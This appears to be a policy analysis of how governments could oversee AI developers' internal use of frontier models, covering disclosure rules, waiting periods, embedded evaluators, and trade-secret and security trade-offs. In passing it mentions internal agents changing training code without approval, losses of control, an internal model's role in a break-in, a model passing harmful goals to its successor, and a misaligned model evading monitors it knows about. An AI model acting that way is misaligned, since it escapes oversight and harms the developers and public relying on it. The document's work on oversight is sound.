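A regulator normally works out whether a law covers a company, demands information and then checks whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal systems, the regulator may be unable to complete the first step. To tell whether the law applies, it needs to know how much compute the company has used, what its systems can do and how staff use them, but it often can't demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

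Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand material from any covered developer, but it would first have to know which developers to ask. A company that never released its system could ignore the programme for years unless an employee reported it.

The companies are probably easier to find than the AI systems they use internally. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations takes so many chips and so much money that few developers could do it unnoticed, and a company with $2 billion in revenue is not obscure. But an outsider would see no sign that the company had finished a new agent, or had just let it change training code without approval. New York doesn't require companies to list such systems in their registration statements, though requiring them to list the frontier models they use would be a small change.

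Existing laws give regulators some information through incident reports and whistleblowers, but neither shows them what normal use looks like, so they can't notice when use is becoming more dangerous. Incident reports only describe things that have already gone wrong, and an employee has to recognise a problem and risk a career to report it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions.

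California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how much officials can miss. If the state's allegations are right, its investigators uncovered, by asking questions, about three times as many losses of control as OpenAI had publicly disclosed. They had reason to ask because the Hugging Face break-in had become public.

The gap has narrowed a little since Kwon and Casper wrote. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and these should cover internal use. If the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act is in force, the federal government could also use it to question a company without first showing that an AI law covers that company.

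### Industries with rules before a sale

Laws on other dangerous products often apply long before the products are sold. Stix and colleagues looked at seven industries, including research reactors and experimental aircraft, and focused on three in which the effects of an accident could spread widely and be hard to reverse.

| Product and activity | What US law requires |
|---|---|
| Possessing or using certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus | Registration with the Department of Health and Human Services, plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and a security risk assessment by the Attorney General |
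| Research on small quantities of a new chemical | An assessment of health risks by the manufacturer, which must also warn everyone who may be exposed, including its own staff |
| Test marketing of a new chemical | An exemption from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which the manufacturer gets by showing that the test poses no unreasonable risk |
| Testing a new pesticide | An experimental use permit from the EPA, which considers earlier tests of toxicity and environmental effects |

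Kwon and Casper add that inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at nuclear plants, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their plans for a clinical trial before it begins.

These examples show that American law can apply before anything is sold. The pathogen rules are the most relevant because possessing the material is enough to trigger them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable threat because someone might steal them.

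The rules for test marketing and pesticides are weaker precedents because they cover activities closer to a small external release than to internal deployment. A company that test-markets a chemical supplies it to a limited number of customers, and one that tests a pesticide outdoors releases it into the environment. The EPA also generally presumes that a pesticide trial on no more than 10 acres of land needs no permit. Stix and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which a government oversees a product before release, so their review shows that such rules are possible but not that they are usual.

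The comparison also fails in more basic ways. Officials can list dangerous pathogens by name because scientists know what each one does, but nobody can list dangerous AI models in advance, so lawmakers use training compute as a rough substitute. A toxin's potency changes little over a few days, while an AI agent can become much more dangerous in that time if someone gives it internet access. Quantity limits make sense for a chemical because a small amount can't harm many people, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model from one set of weights.

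A chemical company also doesn't use an unapproved pesticide to invent its next one, so the EPA can treat research as something people do to a product. The hypothetical company's AI agent is both a research subject and a researcher, so a research exemption could end up covering its most important use. The other industries are a good argument for regulating AI before it is sold, but they don't help much in deciding which systems to regulate or what tests they should pass.

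### Defining which internal uses count

The simplest repair would be for lawmakers to define the internal uses they want to regulate. Kwon and Casper describe two ways to do this. A law could define these uses by what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with fewer safeguards. The invented agent would probably meet all three tests, but the regulator would depend on the company to describe it honestly.

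The alternative is a threshold based on something measurable, such as the total computing power a company uses to run a model. That is easier to check and harder to avoid, but it would miss a dangerous agent that runs only briefly and include a harmless one that summarises emails all day. A law could use both, requiring companies above the threshold to report and basing the safeguards they need on the description of the work.

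ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint for a federal law, avoids part of the problem by counting internal use as deployment. The law would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, the spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly, since developers are learning to build equally capable models with less compute.

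### Disclosing how AI builds AI

ARI's August blueprint explains in detail how a disclosure rule like the one it proposed in October, which DiMolfetta reported, could work.

ARI proposed that each developer report on how far it had automated its research, both every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI took this timetable from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The developers' reports would focus on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for work that AI does on its own, and the share of that work that a person examines.

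Developers would also have to report whether human oversight was meaningful. One test is whether reviewers face so much AI output that they can't properly assess it. Suppose the invented company's agent makes 2,000 changes a day and ten engineers each spend eight hours a day reviewing them. They have an average of 2.4 minutes per change. The company could truthfully say that a person reviews every change, but a regulator who saw those figures would know that the reviews were too short to be worth much.

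This would be a big improvement on California's summaries, which can describe risks in general terms. It would also help with the timing problem, because companies would have to report a sudden increase in automation within days. But the government might not know how to interpret the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says experts disagree about whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or level off. They start from such different assumptions that new data may not settle the argument. CSET still thinks better access to these indicators would be valuable, because the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

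That is a good reason to collect the figures now, while the rules can still be modest. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, similarly concludes that some preparation is justified despite the uncertainty, partly because a political backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

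### Waiting before staff use a model

A more demanding repair would make developers wait before using a new model internally, as Dario Amodei has proposed for models that help to build more capable ones. The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that safety measures that delay only the public release leave staff free to use the model to develop its successor in the meantime. If the model has harmful goals, it could build them into the successor before outsiders have tested either one. The delay also leaves the public and policymakers less aware of what AI can do.

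The post therefore recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument, since an internal-only model played a leading role.

Current testing practice gives some idea of how long a wait might need to be. The EU Code, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, suggests that outside evaluators usually need at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would allow two or three times as long.

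A waiting period would be expensive for a company whose engineers depend on its newest model, especially if foreign competitors didn't have to wait. Legislators would also have to define what counts as a new model. If every update counted, staff could never use the current version. If only a full training run counted, the company could avoid the wait by continuing to improve an old model. Some internal use also helps with safety, because developers learn how a model behaves by giving it real work.

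The post goes further and proposes that companies publicly release models capable of automating AI research before using them for that research themselves. This would stop a developer from getting a secret lead. But it would also give criminals the model sooner and let other developers use it to speed up their own research, which the post says is plausibly the biggest downside of release.

A rule that requires particular tests before broad internal use would probably work better than a fixed waiting period, since a company can wait 60 days without testing anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly advised one developer to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use instead of afterwards. OpenAI has since required a review before a model goes to staff, but no law prevents it from dropping the requirement.

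### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can check what a company says about its internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, under which it can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

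Such access can reveal problems that a written summary wouldn't mention. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A company has an interest in learning about such weaknesses, but it may not want to pay people to look for them or let them publish what they find.

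The main weakness of these arrangements is that they are voluntary. Anthropic chose METR, and no law would prevent it from ending METR's access after an unwelcome report. Redactions can also hide a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators in September, ARI welcomed the commitments but urged the federal government to make them enforceable.

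ARI's blueprint would put government examiners in the companies, modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest American banks. They would check whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

Private evaluators could later take over some compliance checks, but the government would always judge whether a framework was adequate. To keep the evaluators independent, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

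ARI would also let senior officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is a better process than the one Anthropic faced in June, when the Commerce Department's export-control letter could stay in force without a court's approval.

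The government would have to hire experts to carry out the plan, competing for them with the companies it examines. ARI accepts that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer and every type of risk as the industry grows, and that no healthy market of private evaluators exists yet. The government would still learn more from a few examiners with good access than it does from summaries.

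Examiners also need penalties to enforce compliance. Kwon and Casper mention the option of barring a company from releasing products until it shows that its internal systems comply. The invented company wants to sell its next model, so a delayed launch would probably worry it much more than California's $1 million penalty. A developer with no plans to sell anything wouldn't care. Kwon and Casper also list making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent what an internal system can do, which could still work against such a developer.

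### Research burdens, trade secrets and security

Companies could object that these proposals would slow down research. Many experiments fail, and a rule that treated each one as a deployment would require a lot of paperwork about systems nobody uses. Kwon and Casper accept that badly drawn rules could discourage useful experiments. They respond that developers already follow safety and security requirements for comparable models they release, so extending those requirements to internal models would build on existing work.

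That is convincing for a large developer's main internal models, but less so for small experiments. Charnock and colleagues would limit the work by having developers report test scores only after major updates or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Most of the proposals also apply only to very large developers, for which a quarterly report would cost very little compared with training a model.

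Trade secrets are a harder problem. A report on how a company uses its agent could reveal a new training method or a model that competitors don't know about. It could also speed up AI development, because a company that learns a rival has moved most of its computing power to automated research may feel it has to do the same.

The usual reply is to give the details to officials and publish only a summary. California's legislature took this approach with SB 53. According to the State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version would have required developers to publish their risk assessments for internal models, but amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for the state. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets. ARI proposes exempting the reports from freedom-of-information requests and publishing summaries limited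 to safety, evaluation and oversight.

If reports are confidential, independent researchers can't check them, and confidentiality may not protect a company in court. An exemption from freedom-of-information law doesn't prevent a judge from ordering a developer to hand over its records to someone its agent has harmed. ARI proposes that no developer face a penalty just for making a truthful disclosure, but it would not give developers immunity from lawsuits. Allowing lawsuits seems fair to the victims, though a company's lawyers may still advise it to write down as little as possible.

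The security objection is that describing a company's safeguards could help a thief, a dishonest employee or, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a misaligned AI model get around them. A model that knows how its monitors work may avoid them more easily. Delaney and colleagues would therefore describe the measures against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, and publish more about how the company guards against misbehaviour by the AI itself. That split makes sense for human readers, but the published part would still need to leave out details a model could use.

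Even if the public couldn't see them, the security plans of every leading developer would make a government office that held them an attractive target for theft. Regulators could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the company and taking no copies. Illinois will let companies require something similar of their auditors.
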